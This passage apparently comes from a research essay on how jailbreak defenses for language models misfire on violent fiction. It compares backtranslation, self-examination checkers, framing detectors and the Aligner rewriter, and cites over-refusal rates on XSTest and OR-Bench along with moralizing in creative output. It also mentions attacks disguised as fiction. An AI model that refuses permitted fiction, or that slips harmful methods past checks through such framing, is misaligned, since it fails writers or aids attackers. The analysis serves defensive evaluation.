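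A 5% false alarm rate is not a pessimistic assumption. Farzam and colleagues set the threshold for FrameShield, a detector based on how a prompt presents its request, at the 95th percentile for benign prompts, so it should flag about 5% of ordinary prompts. SENTINEL's threshold was set to allow fewer false alarms, but on Mistral it still refused about a quarter of the safe but harmful-sounding prompts in OR-Bench.

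The defense can still be worthwhile with this many false alarms, because one set of working bomb instructions could do more damage than refusing thousands of legitimate scenes. But the false alarms limit what a service can reasonably do after a block. In the example, suspending every user whose request was blocked would punish about 51 legitimate users for each harmful one.

Running the check only on conversations that a lightweight filter has flagged can make a larger share of its blocks correct. If one in 20 flagged conversations is harmful, about half of the conversations the same defense blocks would be harmful. But a filter that reacts to dark themes would also flag a lot of crime and horror fiction. If the defense wrongly blocks 20% of the harmless conversations in this group, only about 20% of the blocked conversations would be harmful.

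### Possible remedies

#### Asking about usable detail

The simplest change is to have the self-examination prompt ask whether the text gives a reader specific information that would help them cause serious harm in real life. Ruth's first scene should pass, and the scene where she explains her method should fail. A second question could cover text that is harmful in itself, such as a realistic threat.

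Written policies already make similar distinctions. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an earlier version of the HaloGuard monitor, includes an example policy that lists writing fictional violence, thrillers and historical battle scenes as harmless. *GLiGuard* defines its violence category as content that promotes, glorifies or gives instructions for violence. "Glorifies" is harder to apply to fiction than "gives instructions", because a killer who narrates a novel may be proud of the killing.

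Even with a better question, the checking model must be capable enough to answer it. A small model may be unable to determine whether the method in a story would work, and might flag invented chemistry or miss a real procedure described in a character's slang.

A similar change to backtranslation could be to ask the inferring model for the most harmful request that the draft fully answers. Ruth's first scene would be a useless answer to a question about how to poison someone, so the model would have reason not to infer that question. But it might also miss partial answers that would help an attacker.

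#### Showing the checker the prompt

The novelist's prompt might mention earlier chapters, a detective and a publisher's deadline. A checker that reads these details is more likely to recognize the scene as fiction, but an attacker can invent them too. In one of the training examples that Farzam and colleagues print, a request for a guide to cheating in online exams is disguised as a movie script. Brown and colleagues found that reading the prompt can also expose the checker to attacks aimed at it.

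FrameShield judges only a prompt's framing, comparing it with that of about 1,200 benign prompts and flagging the prompts that differ most. It could therefore flag a novelist's prompt for an unusual premise, whatever the scene contains, especially if the benign prompts include little fiction.

A safer rule would let the story in the prompt excuse a violent scene with no usable detail, but not a working method. The checker would first look for usable detail in the draft alone, and read the prompt only if it found none. An attacker's invented novel would then help only with drafts of little practical use. Nobody seems to have tested this rule.

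#### Relying on the fit test

Backtranslation's fit test might keep Ruth's scene from being refused, since a story is an unlikely reply to a question about how to poison someone. But the mismatch is mostly at the start of the story, and the test averages across 150 tokens, which could dilute the mismatch enough that the scene is refused anyway.

Suppose the scene's tokens would have an average log-probability of −1.7 given a request for a scene. If the question about poisoning makes each of the first ten tokens about 20 times less likely, the average falls by 0.2 to −1.9. That is still above the threshold of −2.0, so the defense would ask the target model the question and then block the scene. If the prose were slightly less predictable and the average started at −1.9, it would fall to −2.1 and the defense would let the scene through. The outcome would depend on the novelist's style, which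 is unrelated to harm.

The defense could also infer an innocent request and keep whichever fits the draft better, but this would restore the role-play disguise it is meant to remove. It would keep "Write a scene in which a woman poisons her brother-in-law" for the harmless scene. But for the scene that includes the poisoning method, "Write a scene in which Ruth tells her sister how she did it" would also fit better than a plain question about poisoning.

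#### Rewriting the passage

When a scene contains a usable method, a system could remove the substance and the dose and leave the rest. The novelist would keep the confession between the sisters without giving an attacker a method that works. This suits the second scene better than the first, which has nothing to remove.

The evidence on rewriting is mixed. Mia and colleagues tested Aligner, a separately trained model that revises unsafe answers. On Llama, it reduced the nine attacks' average success rate from 34.00% to 4.22%. But on XSTest, over-refusal rose from 8.0% to 16.4%, and the helpfulness score for safe prompts fell from 65.20% to 29.75%, so Aligner must have changed many answers that needed no revision. Harmful answers to the plainly worded unsafe prompts rose from 2.51% to 23.81%, perhaps because Aligner rewrote some of Llama's refusals as helpful replies.

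Rewriting fiction to make it safe can also change its tone. *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026) looked for unwanted habits in a model's creative writing, with no safety rewriter involved. Annotators found moralizing in 25.0% of the outputs and policing of the writer's tone in 20.8%. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 24 outputs, so the true rates could be quite different. Still, a model asked to make Ruth's confession safe might also make her remorseful. A service could reduce this risk by changing only the sentences that contain the method and showing the writer what it changed.

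#### Testing with matched scenes

Any of these remedies would need a test that keeps the subject the same and changes only the usable detail. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) used this kind of design for political persuasion in *Safety for Whom?*. Each pair of prompts shared a topic but differed in intent, so that a model should refuse one and answer the other.

Training on such pairs also helped, reducing refusals of the harmless prompts in pairs kept out of training from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%. By contrast, López-Ávila and colleagues trained a model to refuse harmful political prompts, and one version became much safer on general tests but refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 2%. These results are for a model deciding whether to answer a prompt, so a checker that reads drafts might not improve as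 much.

For fiction, each pair could be the same scene with and without a working method. If a checker blocks both versions of Ruth's scene, it is reacting to the murder. It fails to detect the method if it releases both. Testers could also run the pairs through backtranslation and read the inferred requests to see where each false alarm began.
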